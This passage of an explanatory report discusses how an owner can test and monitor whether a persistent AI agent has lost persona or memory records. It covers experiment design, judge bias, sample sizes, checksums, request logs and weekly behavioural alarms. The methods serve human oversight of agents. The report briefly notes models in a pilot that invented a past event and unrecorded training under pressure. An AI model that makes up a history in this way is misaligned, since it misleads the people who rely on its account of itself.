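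The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times for MiniMax, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.04. A modified harness called Hermes+ raised the average gap from 0.13 to 0.15, but they don't treat this as a stable improvement because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap also varied widely between families, from −0.23 to +0.44 with MiniMax in the original harness. In the Agent-Zero harness, the same model did worse with its records than without them, by 0.08 overall and 0.27 on memory tasks.

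These results show that removing stored records can change what an agent does, but not which records were responsible, because the "off" setting blocks memories, saved procedures, user profiles and session history together. The records are also mostly about users and work, not about the agent itself. A test of Mira's character needs to remove a narrower set of records.

### Deletion, replacement and reversal

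An experimenter can change a persona memory in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Manipulation | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | the full effect of losing it | also shortens the context and moves other text |
| Replace it with neutral text of equal length | the effect of its content | the neutral text may have effects of its own |
| Swap in another agent's persona text | whether behaviour follows the text | removes one character and adds another |
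| Reverse one trait and keep the rest | whether the model responds to that trait | can exaggerate the effect of a loss |
| Restore the original record | whether the change is reversible | memories made in the meantime may sustain it |

Deleting a record most closely reproduces its loss, so it is the natural test for an owner who wants to know what effect a loss would have. But Hermes inserts a default identity when SOUL.md is missing, so deleting that file replaces the identity instead of removing it. The experimenter should therefore check the text that the harness sends to the model, not just the folder.

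Reversal usually has a larger effect than deletion. Suppose a cautious model asks before 95% of payments without any persona text and 97% with Mira's sentence. If the experimenter reverses the sentence to "I take irreversible steps without asking", the rate might fall to 20%. This would show that the model responds to what the sentence says, even though deleting the original sentence would lower the rate by only two points.

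A swap needs an unaltered control as well as a donor. For its transplants, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* also restarted each agent unchanged, to rule out the restart as the cause of the difference. Restoration is most convincing when the behaviour returns immediately, as it did in all ten of Paul's sessions in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* If the behaviour doesn't return, the result is harder to interpret, because the record may already have affected behaviour and left traces in later memories, as Tallam's edit-and-revert experiment suggests.

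### Length, position and unintended content

Removing 500 words from the start of a context shortens the context and moves the remaining text earlier. Either change could affect the agent even if the removed words were irrelevant.

The same problem arises in reverse when an experimenter adds text. *Does doubling a user profile change the effect of an instruction*, a post about a small experiment, describes a careful attempt to deal with it. GPT-5.2 received a profile of memories about a user, followed by a question, with or without an instruction to use memories only when they were directly relevant. The author then doubled each profile by writing one new memory for every existing one, rejecting any that repeated or contradicted other memories or that might cause the behaviour under study. The author put the new memories first so that the original ones stayed closest to the question.

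Without the instruction, the rate of sycophantic answers was 58% with the original profiles and 50% with the doubled ones. With only 200 questions, some of this difference may be chance, but an eight-point shift from supposedly harmless additions suggests that the effect of a single record could be hard to measure. The author was testing whether the instruction worked differently with a longer profile. It reduced sycophancy by 16.5 points with the original profiles and 18.5 with the doubled ones. The two-point difference had an uncertainty range from −7.5 to +12, so the author called the result inconclusive. The author also acknowledged that doubling changed the profile's content and the position of the old memories as well as the number of memories, and didn't know how to separate these effects.

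Replacing Mira's sentence with a neutral one solves part of the problem. The replacement should have the same number of tokens, sit in the same place and use the same first-person style, for example "I file supplier letters in the folder for the current month." Even this sentence describes an orderly agent, which might make the model more likely to ask first. Testing several unrelated replacements would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

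*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) turns this idea into a formal test. It tests whether a change in the prompt affects the answers more than rewordings the user considers equivalent, rather than whether two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers. If five neutral sentences give Mira asking rates between 58% and 63%, and her real sentence gives 80%, the content of the real sentence probably matters. If the neutral rates ranged from 55% to 78%, the same 80% would be much weaker evidence.

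### Actions, judges and blind scoring

The best outcome to measure for Mira is whether she sent the owner a question before she requested the payment. The harness logs both actions, so a program can check their order without interpreting her prose. Her own account of her habits is a poor substitute, as the questionnaire experiments showed. An experimenter who wants both measures should observe the action first and ask the questions in a separate session.

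Some cases still need judgement. Mira might write "I'm about to settle the Harlow invoice" and pay it ten seconds later. The experimenter should decide before the runs whether this counts as asking, since afterwards it would be easy to choose the rule that favours the expected result.

A judge model can apply such a rule to many runs, but different judges apply it differently. In PAI-Bench, Zhao and Zhao had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade the same 768 answers on a five-step scale. The two gave the same grade to only 371 answers (48%), though they were within one step on 652 (85%). Claude's average was 12.5 percentage points lower. If one judge scored the runs with a record and the other scored the runs without it, the experimenter could find a 12.5-point difference even if the record had no effect.

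Using the same judge for both conditions removes a constant difference in strictness but not a bias that depends on the condition, so the condition should be hidden from the judge. Tallam's judge saw the persona text with each answer, which revealed the condition. Hiding the text may not be enough, because persona text often changes an agent's tone, and the tone could also reveal the condition. Researchers can show the judge only the actions, or ask it to guess the condition and check whether it does better than chance.

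A judge's scores also depend on what it reads alongside the answers. In the profile-doubling experiment, the author showed the judge the doubled profile in every condition, so that only GPT-5.2's answers varied. The judge therefore rescored answers it had already scored with the original profile, and the measured rate of failure to use relevant personal information rose from 15% to 18%. This change was larger than the two-point effect the author was looking for.

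Comparing the judge model with people gives some idea of its reliability. Xue and colleagues had two people score 48 answers without knowing the model, the harness or whether the records were on. They gave identical scores on 83% of the answers. The judge was within 0.25 of their average on 69% of the answers and within 0.5 on 92%. These margins are wide on a one-point scale because the benchmark's effects were between 0.13 and 0.24, although random errors partly cancel over many episodes.

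Random errors also make effects look smaller. Suppose Mira really asks in 80% of runs with her records and 60% without them, but the judge misclassifies one run in ten in each condition. The measured rates will be 74% and 58%, so a true difference of 20 points is measured as 16.

### How many runs the experiment needs

To plan the experiment, the owner needs a guess at the size of the effect. The number of runs in each condition is then roughly

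$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates of asking in the two conditions. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Power is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of the assumed size.

For Mira's rates of 80% with both records and 60% with neither, the formula gives 79 runs per condition, or 158 in total. The imperfect judge raises this to about 134 per condition, so a reliable outcome measure can save many runs.

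Even a successful experiment of this size gives only a rough estimate of the effect. If the observed difference is 20 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 34, so the owner can conclude that the records affect behaviour, but not precisely by how much.

Repeating one task 79 times also shows only what Mira does on that task. She might ask about the Harlow invoice because the supplier is new, and pay everyone else without asking. A better test uses many different payments, gives the same ones to both conditions, and mixes the order of the runs so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect only one condition.

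### Records that cover for each other

The sentence in Mira's persona text and her memory of the correction over Harlow both make her more likely to ask. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that either record is nearly enough by itself.

| Persona sentence | Harlow correction | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 80% |
| Present | Removed | 78% |
| Removed | Present | 78% |
| Removed | Removed | 60% |

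Deleting both records lowers the rate by 20 points, but deleting either one alone lowers it by only 2. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 6,500 runs per condition. With 79 runs, the power would be about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. An experimenter who deleted one record at a time would therefore probably conclude that neither mattered.

The Shapley share, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total effect fairly between the records. It adds the records one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it arrives. With two records there are only two orders. If $v$ is the rate of asking with a given set of records, $P$ the persona sentence and $M$ the memory, then

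$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P,M) - v(M)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(78-60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-78) = 10$$

The memory's share is also 10 points, and the two shares add up to the full 20. Estimating them requires all four conditions in the table. About 146 runs in each, or 584 in total, would be enough to detect a share of 10 points with 80% power, compared with the 13,000 runs needed to detect the effect of a single deletion.

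The shares don't reveal how the records work together. Suppose the second record instead says "The bank cannot recall a transfer", and Mira needs both that fact and her sentence about irreversible steps to conclude that she should ask. She would then ask in 80% of runs with both records and 60% with either one or neither. The shares would again be 10 each, but deleting either record would now cost the full 20 points. The experimenter can distinguish the cases with the interaction

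$$v(P,M) - v(P) - v(M) + v(\varnothing)$$

which is −16 for the overlapping records and +20 for the records that depend on each other. An owner should report it along with the shares, because a backup copy protects against the loss of one record only when the records overlap.

Xue and colleagues found interactions of this sort between parts of a harness. Hermes+ makes five changes to how an agent plans, stores and retrieves. On tasks that required replacing outdated information, the original harness had a gap of 0.12. On its own, the best change raised the gap to 0.16, and three of the others lowered it, but all five together raised it to 0.24. In a separate diagnosis of tasks that reuse procedures, removing one change from the full system improved the gap from 0.085 to 0.108, and removing another cut it to 0.042. These procedural figures are not very reliable, because the full system's gap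 on procedural tasks was −0.02 in the main comparison.

The number of conditions doubles with each record, so ten records would need 1,024. An experimenter can instead sample the possible orders at random. An owner with less time could first remove the whole persona memory to see whether any of it matters, then restore the records one by one.

### Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

Measuring the rate of a single behaviour detects a loss only if the experimenter has picked a behaviour that the loss changes. Mira might still ask about payments but become careless with dates or blunter with suppliers. Tests that compare whole distributions of behaviour can detect a wider range of changes.

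Many of these tests use permutation. Suppose the experimenter has 79 runs with Mira's records and 79 without, and finds some difference between them. If the records had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary. The experimenter therefore pools the 158 runs, deals them at random into two groups of 79 and measures the difference again. After, say, 999 reshuffles, the p-value is

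$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reshuffles with a difference at least as large}}{1 + 999}$$

If 12 reshuffles match or exceed the original difference, the p-value is 0.013. The method works for almost any measure of difference, provided the runs are independent. If the runs cover several tasks, the labels should be reshuffled only within each task.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply this to free text. They sample answers before and after a change to the prompt or the model, and convert each answer into an embedding. They then compare the similarities among the original answers with those between original and new answers. If the change has no effect, the two sets should look alike. They reshuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer aren't independent.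 A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in the kind of meaning the embedding captures.

The choice of measure matters just as much in Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, who wanted to check whether companies that sell access to a model really serve the model they advertise. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $k$ for the similarity of two outputs, $y, y'$ for outputs from one source and $z, z'$ for outputs from the other, it is

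$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

The MMD is zero when outputs are as similar across the two sources as within them. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as storing the model's weights at lower precision. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. An experimenter can also define similarity by one feature, such as whether Mira asked. The MMD is then the squared difference between the feature's rates in the two sources, which is 0.04 for Mira, and the test covers only that behaviour.

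Several later tests use other signals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores the service's answers under the claimed model, so it needs no new reference answers. Both need more access to a model than most owners have. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several next tokens are almost equally likely, because small changes are easiest to detect there.

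For agents, the most relevant successor is *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares actions instead of text. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar event, and records which one the model picks. It randomises the order of the tools and matches the lengths of their descriptions. With 20 such situations and 50 samples of each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. With only five samples per situation, it distinguished 66%. Tripling the number of situations to 60 raised this to just 69%, while raising the samples to ten per situation gave 94%.

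Wang and colleagues also changed the system prompt of five small models. The new prompt was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, the rank-based test in 8, and the test of tool choices in only one. Wang and colleagues count these detections as false alarms because the models' weights had not changed.

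A test for a lost persona text should detect a change in the system prompt, but the text-based tests are too sensitive to be much use without a neutral control. Gao and colleagues' test reacted to a single space in three of the five models, so a positive result wouldn't show that Mira's character had changed. The tool test is not sensitive enough, because the tools were interchangeable and nothing in the prompts gave the model a reason to prefer one. A version for Mira should offer actions that her persona text treats differently, such as paying and asking the owner.

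The spread of behaviour needs measuring too, because a loss can change it without changing the average. Suppose a judge scores Mira's caution from 1 to 7, and she always gets a 4 with her persona text. Without it, she gets a 1 in half the runs and a 7 in the other half. Her average is still 4, but her owner can no longer predict what she will do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) explains that a paired permutation test on average differences is good at detecting a shift in one direction, while a chi-squared test is better at detecting a change in the shape of the distribution.

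When the owner doesn't know what might have changed, a language model can suggest differences to test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model reads about 20 pairs of answers from before and after an intervention and proposes a difference in plain language. A blinded test then checks the proposal on answers that weren't used to generate it, with a correction for testing many proposals. The test needs separate answers because anyone who searches one batch of runs for differences will find some by chance.

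### What a null result can mean

Suppose the experiment finds no difference. There are at least five possible reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible reason | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The record never reached the model | read the logged context for the call that made the decision | the record is missing even from runs that should include it |
| The model ignored the record | reverse the sentence and confirm that it is in context | no change, although a blunt order does change the behaviour |
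| Another record duplicated it | remove the suspected duplicate as well | behaviour changes only when both are gone |
| It matched the default character | remove the entire persona memory | no change, although reversing the sentence does change the behaviour |
| The probes were insensitive | add a blunt order to do the opposite | even the order makes no difference |

It is easiest to start by checking the log for the record, because if it was absent from both conditions, the experiment compared two identical agents. The agent may never have saved the record at all. In one family of database-migration tasks, Xue and colleagues found that Hermes+ never saved the procedure during its learning sessions, so giving later sessions access to the store couldn't help.

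*PAST-Bench* therefore also scores whether the agent wrote the expected record, retrieved it and applied it correctly. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, had the same gap of 0.13 when run with MiniMax, but scored 0.64 and 0.57 respectively on this second measure. The traces show that a record was available and probably used, but not that the agent needed it. Xue and colleagues suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting individual records as the next step.

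A probe is often insensitive because Mira's behaviour on it is already nearly certain, so even an influential record can hardly change the rate. Payments she handles differently from run to run, perhaps moderate ones to a familiar supplier, will reveal much more than a large transfer to a stranger. The blunt order in the table should also push against her usual behaviour, and the experimenter should run it with a dummy payment tool.

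A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the loss had no effect. If Mira asks in 80% of 79 runs in both conditions, the 95% interval for the difference still extends about 12 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take roughly 490 runs per condition. The owner should decide in advance how large a drop would matter, and do enough runs to rule out a drop of that size.

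Even if the record matches the model's default character and removing it has no measurable effect, the owner still has a reason to keep it, because removing it may change behaviour under a different model.

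## How a loss would be noticed in a running agent

An experimenter who removes Mira's persona text knows what is missing and since when, and can compare her with a copy that still has it. If a record disappears while Mira is in normal use, her owner doesn't know when it happened, has no intact copy for comparison, and has no prompt to look for it. Even if her behaviour changes, the cause could be a model update, a new version of the harness or seasonal changes in the invoices.

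Delay also makes a loss harder to repair, because Mira keeps writing memories without her persona text. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is still changing. For Mira that is her memory, which changes daily, while SOUL.md may stay the same for months.

An agent's owner can look for a loss in the stored files, in the text the harness sends to the model, and in the agent's behaviour.

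### Stored files

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes the code. A program that recalculates the checksum of SOUL.md every hour can alert the owner to a deletion or an overwrite within the hour. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of the file, so the owner can see which lines changed and restore them.

A checksum works well for persona text because that text seldom changes. MEMORY.md changes most days, so a checksum would raise an alarm just as often, and the owner would soon stop looking. A better check for that file is to keep a short list of records that must survive, such as the correction over Harlow, and have a program search for each one. An exact search will flag harmless rewording as well as a damaging summary, but the list is short enough for the owner to read every case.

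Tallam proposes a score for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the part changes, $c$ how strongly it affects the rest, $r$ how easily someone can reverse a change, and $o$ how easily someone can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and changes to the weights 0.90. The score for self-description is low partly because Tallam rates it as fully observable. That is true of the file, but Paul's file was intact while the model received none of it. If the owner never checks what the model receives, an observability of 0.1 would be more realistic and would raise the score to 0.17.

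### The text sent to the model

A request log records everything the model receives in each call. It should capture the text just before the text leaves the owner's system, because a log kept earlier may record only what the harness was supposed to send. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro found the fault in Paul by reading the source code and used such a log to confirm it. Even an alarm on the length of the system prompt would have caught the fault earlier.

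A program can check for missing persona text simply by searching every request for the sentence "I ask the owner before any step that I cannot reverse" and for the last line of the file, in case the harness has cut off the end. It should also search the sub-agents' requests, since a sub-agent may make the payment.

The loss of a record that the harness fetches by search is harder to notice, because such records are usually absent anyway. The Harlow correction, for example, isn't needed for a request about the office calendar. The owner therefore needs a rule for when each record must be present, such as requiring the correction whenever the model is about to pay a supplier. The owner couldn't write such rules for a year of notes, but could for a dozen important records. The owner can also test the search directly by running a few typical requests through it each night and checking whether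 the expected records come back. Some of these requests should be indirect, since Li and colleagues found that memory systems that pass on direct requests often fail on indirect ones.

Mira's request logs would contain the firm's mail and bank details, so the owner may prefer to store only the result of each check. Some hosted products may not show the full request.

### Behaviour

Users sometimes notice a loss without any monitoring. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, describes OpenClaw users whose agents, after compaction, asked about things they had discussed an hour earlier. Such questions make a missing fact easy to spot, but a missing habit is much harder to notice. If Mira stops asking before she pays, for example, the user may first learn of it from a bank statement.

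Scheduled probes can find such a change sooner, but they have to resemble Mira's real work. Paul's harness left out the persona text only on resumed turns, so a monitor that opened a new session for every probe would have missed the fault. Some of Mira's probes should resume an old session, and others go through a group chat or a sub-agent. The monitor should also read her replies before any delivery software edits them, because in Paul's case that software removed the clearest sign of the fault.

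The probes should run on a copy of Mira with a dummy payment tool, and the owner should discard whatever the copy writes to memory. Otherwise her log would fill up with test payments, and she might start to copy her own behaviour in them.

The table shows how the three kinds of check deal with the five forms of loss.

| Form of loss | Stored files | Request log | Behavioural probes |
|---|---|---|---|
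| Deletion | caught | caught, if a rule requires the record | caught only if behaviour changes |
| Overwriting | caught, but someone must read the difference | caught by a search for the exact sentence | caught only if behaviour changes |
| Summarising | caught only if the summary replaces saved text | caught by a search for the exact sentence | caught only if the lost detail affects a probe |
| Failed retrieval | missed | caught, if a rule requires the record | caught only if a probe depends on that record |
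| Stored but not delivered | missed | caught | caught only if a probe takes the affected route |

The request log is the best way to detect a loss, because every form of loss ends with a record missing from the context. The log can't show whether the model uses the records that do reach the context. Only probes can show that, but their results can also change for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Whether the agent could report the loss

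Mira can't tell her owner that the Harlow correction is missing from her memory, because without it her context looks just like that of an agent who never paid Harlow without asking.

An agent can notice a loss when another record refers to what is missing. If Mira's persona text includes "My lessons about payments are numbered 1 to 12" and her store holds only eleven, she can find the gap by counting.

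Models have been bad at finding missing text, even when given the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best average score was 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both overlooking missing lines and listing lines that weren't missing. Inserted lines were far easier to find, with three of the models scoring about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code.

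The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so an agent that has lost one record out of hundreds may struggle to notice. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, has no token to draw on at a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Mira's numbered list would work similarly, by leaving some text where the record used to be.

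These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably do better when they can compare two texts line by line. Mira, however, would have no original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies this harder case in clinical notes. In one example, a judge model that assessed each note as a whole approved all three versions, while a procedure that checked one fact at a time found a missing fact, and a physician agreed. The paper also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

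An owner who wants Mira's help should therefore ask about particular records, not whether anything is missing. The same weakness could affect a judge model that scores her probes. It might flag a wrong amount but miss that she never asked the owner, so a program should check whether she asked.

### Questions that only the history can settle

An agent asked about an event it has no record of may also invent an answer that fits its persona well enough to satisfy its owner. He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, designed a test to distinguish a recorded past from a plausible one. They write pairs of life histories with the same public profile (name, age, home region, occupation, education, interests and broad personality) but different private events. In their example, one software engineer from Montana has never been to Asia, while another with the same profile lived in Kyoto for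 three years. If asked about a tea shop in Kyoto, an agent that has only the profile might well describe one, which would be false for the engineer who never went there.

The test has a ceiling for agents that have only the profile. Suppose $m$ histories share one profile, and write $A_i$ for the set of answers that are right for history $i$. If no answer $a$ is right for two histories, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pr[a \in A_i] \le \frac{1}{m}$$

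The agent reads the same profile and question in every case, so it gives each answer with the same probability whichever history is supposed to be its own. Each answer is right for at most one history, so the probabilities of being right add up to at most 1 across the histories. With two histories, even a perfect model can't average more than 50% accuracy. Mira would be in this position if she lost her memories and kept her persona text.

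The test uses eight kinds of probe. The examples for Mira are invented.

| What the probe tests | Example for Mira |
|---|---|
| An event that happened | Which supplier did you pay without asking? |
| An event that didn't happen | What did the owner say when you cancelled the Benton order? |
| Where knowledge came from | Who told you that the bank can recall a transfer? |
| What the agent knew at an earlier date | Had the owner corrected you about Harlow by March? |
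| What it may disclose, and to whom | A supplier asks what the owner thinks of its prices. |
| How a belief changed | What did you do about small payments before the correction? |
| Resistance to a false past | A user insists repeatedly that Mira promised a refund. |
| Memory across sessions | What nickname did we agree on yesterday for the office move? |

He and Yu plan to use 25 pairs of histories and about 10,000 probes, but so far have reported a pilot with two pairs and 22 probes, run on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten probes had answers that could fit only one of the two histories in a pair. On these, both models scored 0% with the profile alone and between 87.5% and 100% with the history, whether they received it in full, through a search or as a structured summary.

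The models scored 0% rather than closer to 50% because their answers nearly always fitted neither history. Both "I don't know" and a third, invented past count as fitting neither, so the score doesn't show how often the models made something up. They sometimes did. Even with all the relevant evidence in context, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed under pressure that it had attended a genetics symposium that never took place, and Claude Opus 5 claimed medical training that was not in its history.

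The pilot can't support finer comparisons. Six of the eight kinds of probe had only two questions each. The researchers also corrected their scoring program after an earlier round of scoring, which changed the verdict on 69 of 384 responses, and human annotators haven't done the planned check. These problems can't explain the gap between 0% and nearly 100%, but the design nearly guaranteed a gap that large because the answers were only in the history.

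Mira's owner can use the same idea on a small scale by writing questions about real and invented events and first asking them of a copy that has her persona text but not her memories. The owner should drop any question the copy answers correctly, because it doesn't test her memories. Mira's answers to the remaining questions show whether her memories still reach the model, but not whether she acts on them.

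### Five measures of a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, propose a broader set of measures that an owner could track over time.

| Measure | What it calculates | What a low score would mean for Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | share of fresh starts in which the agent's self-description matches the same reference | she gives a different name or role in some sessions |
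| Continuity | share of questions about earlier parts of a session that it answers correctly | she forgets an amount from ten messages ago |
| Consistency | share of pairs of reworded questions that get equivalent answers | "deal with" and "settle" lead to different answers |
| Persistence | similarity of its self-descriptions in consecutive sessions | she describes her aims differently from one session to the next |
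| Recovery | share of a change that a correction reverses | reminding her of her persona text has little effect |

Persistence sounds like the natural measure for detecting a loss, but the formula is poorly suited to that. Let $\bar d$ be the average distance between self-descriptions from consecutive sessions, and $d_{\max}$ the largest distance between any two. Apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero, the score is

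$$\mathcal{P} = 1 - \frac{\bar d}{d_{\max}}$$

Suppose Mira describes herself in one way for five sessions, loses her persona text, and describes herself in another way for the next five. Only one of the nine steps between sessions shows any change, so her score is 0.89 even though the loss is permanent. If she had drifted the same distance in nine equal steps, her score would be the same. But if all ten descriptions differed from one another by the same trivial amount, the score would be close to 0, because the formula divides by the largest distance between any two descriptions. Comparing each session with a description saved when Mira was known to be working properly would avoid both problems.

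Recovery does make that comparison. Apart from the same tiny term, it is

$$R_k = \max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d(S_{\text{after } k \text{ corrections}},\,S_{\text{original}})}{d(S_{\text{drifted}},\,S_{\text{original}})}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two states $S$ of the agent. Each state can be represented, for example, by the agent's answer to a standard question. If Mira's answers are 0.5 away from the original after the loss and 0.1 away after one reminder, $R_1$ is 0.8.

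Perrier and Bennett tried the measures in five small experiments with GPT-4o mini. Identifiability was 0 in all five, and persistence was 1 in three. They attribute the zeros to the agent's failure to state its defined name and role, but add that a looser matching rule might give higher scores. The scores also didn't track performance well. In one experiment, persistence was 1 both with and without retrieved memory, but the agent made better plans without it. The measures mostly cover what an agent states about itself, so an owner would still need to test its behaviour.

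### A weekly alarm for Mira

Suppose the owner gives a copy of Mira 20 different payment requests every week and counts a response as correct if she asks before paying. She gets 80% right with her records and 60% without them, as in the earlier invented example. The alarm goes off at 12 or fewer correct. If the probes are independent and equally difficult, the chance of an alarm in a given week is

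$$P(X \le 12) = \sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{20}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{20-i}$$

where $p$ is her true rate. This gives 3.2% at 80% and 58% at 60%. After a loss, the alarm therefore takes an average of 1/0.58, or about 1.7, weekly tests to go off. Moving the threshold trades false alarms against delay.

| Alarm at | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm each week after the loss | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
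| 11 or fewer | 0.5 | 40% | 2.5 weeks |
| 12 or fewer | 1.7 | 58% | 1.7 weeks |
| 13 or fewer | 4.5 | 75% | 1.3 weeks |

The real wait could be longer. These figures assume that Mira's rate drops to 60% immediately, but her memories may keep the habit going for a while after her persona text is gone. The probes may not be independent either, since one slow memory store could spoil several in the same week.

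The weekly threshold can also miss a sustained drop. Scores of 14, 13, 13 and 13 would never trigger it, but they total 53 correct out of 80, when the owner would expect 64. If nothing had changed, a four-week total that low would occur less than 1% of the time, so the owner should track the running total as well.

### Redundant records

An owner might instead prefer to make a loss harmless. Menon argues that agents are fragile because they keep their identity in a single store, whereas people keep theirs in several. The neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., for example, couldn't form new memories but retained skills and emotional responses. Menon proposes six identity anchors, which are stored records that help keep an agent's behaviour the same across sessions: SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, and separate files for learned procedures, for what matters most, for relationships, and for a summary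 of values and style to check behaviour against. An agent has resilience of degree $k$ if its identity survives the complete loss of any $k-1$ anchors.

If anchor $j$ carries a share $w_j$ of the agent's identity, the amount left after its loss is at least

$$1 - w_j - \sum_{i \ne j}\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the damage to another anchor that depended on the lost one. With six equal and independent anchors, at least 83% would remain. If each of the other five lost 0.1 because it referred to the missing file, the guarantee would fall to 33%. Much therefore depends on how independent the files are, which nobody has tested. Menon acknowledges this, and has implemented only SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. Menon credits that pair with resilience of degree 2, but in the transplant experiments, replacing either the persona text or the memories moved agents about halfway to the donor, so one of the two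 may preserve much less than the whole character.

Redundancy also makes the loss of a single record harder to detect. In the earlier example, Mira asked first in 80% of cases with both her persona sentence and the Harlow correction, 78% with only one of them and 60% with neither. At 78%, the weekly alarm goes off in 5.4% of weeks, compared with 3.2% when nothing is wrong. The owner would wait 19 weeks on average for an alarm and could easily dismiss it as false. If the remaining record then disappeared, Mira's rate would drop by 18 percentage points.

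Menon expects damage to one anchor to create an inconsistency with the others, which a drift test would detect. The proposed test asks the agent a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a short code and counts how many positions differ from a saved code. Because the test examines only the agent's answers, it would miss any damage for which the other anchors fully compensate.

Each backup record therefore needs its own check. Suppose each of Mira's two records has a 2% chance of disappearing each month, independently of the other. If nobody checks them, there is about a 15% chance that both will be gone after two years. If a program checks the files every month and replaces any that are missing, the chance that both are ever missing at once falls to about 1% over the same period. This calculation wouldn't hold if a harness fault dropped both records at once, and checking the files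 wouldn't reveal that fault.

### Finding the cause

When the alarm goes off, the owner should first repeat the test with more probes. With 80 probes, Mira should get about 64 right if nothing has changed and about 48 if her rate has fallen to 60%, and the ranges of likely scores in the two cases seldom overlap.

If the drop is real, the owner can make two copies of Mira and, in one of them, put the missing record back in its old position in the model's context. The request log should show that the record is there. The owner then runs the same probes on both copies.

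It also helps to take logged requests from a good week, each from a moment when Mira had to decide about a payment, and resend them to the model unchanged. This bypasses the harness and the current records, so any change in the answers must come from the model or the provider's service. The table shows the results to expect from each cause, using invented rates.

| Cause | Unrestored copy | Restored copy | Old requests sent again |
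|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or undelivered record | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Other harness change, such as new tool descriptions | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Model update | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New mix of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A new mix of tasks can't set off the weekly alarm, because the probes stay the same. But it can lower the share of real payments that Mira asks about, for instance if more of them are now routine. If that share falls while her probe score holds steady, the cause is probably a change in the work rather than in Mira.

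An improvement in the restored copy doesn't prove that losing the record caused the drop. If the owner puts the sentence just before the payment request, where it is more prominent than it used to be, it might raise the rate even if a model update caused the drop. The owner should therefore also check the log to confirm that the record was absent before the restoration.

A loss is still possible if restoring the persona text doesn't improve the agent's behaviour. Memories formed without it may keep the new behaviour going, as they may have done in Tallam's experiment. The owner should test another copy with both the persona text and the memories from before the drop. If that copy recovers and the copy with only the persona text restored doesn't, the later memories are sustaining the change.

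The owner will then want to know when the loss happened, to find out which payments Mira made without the record. If there are daily copies of the stored files, the owner can test the middle copy to see which half of the period contains the loss, then repeat the test on that half. Finding the day this way takes at most five tests for 30 days. If the files are intact but the record is not reaching the model, a program can search the request log for the last call that contained it.
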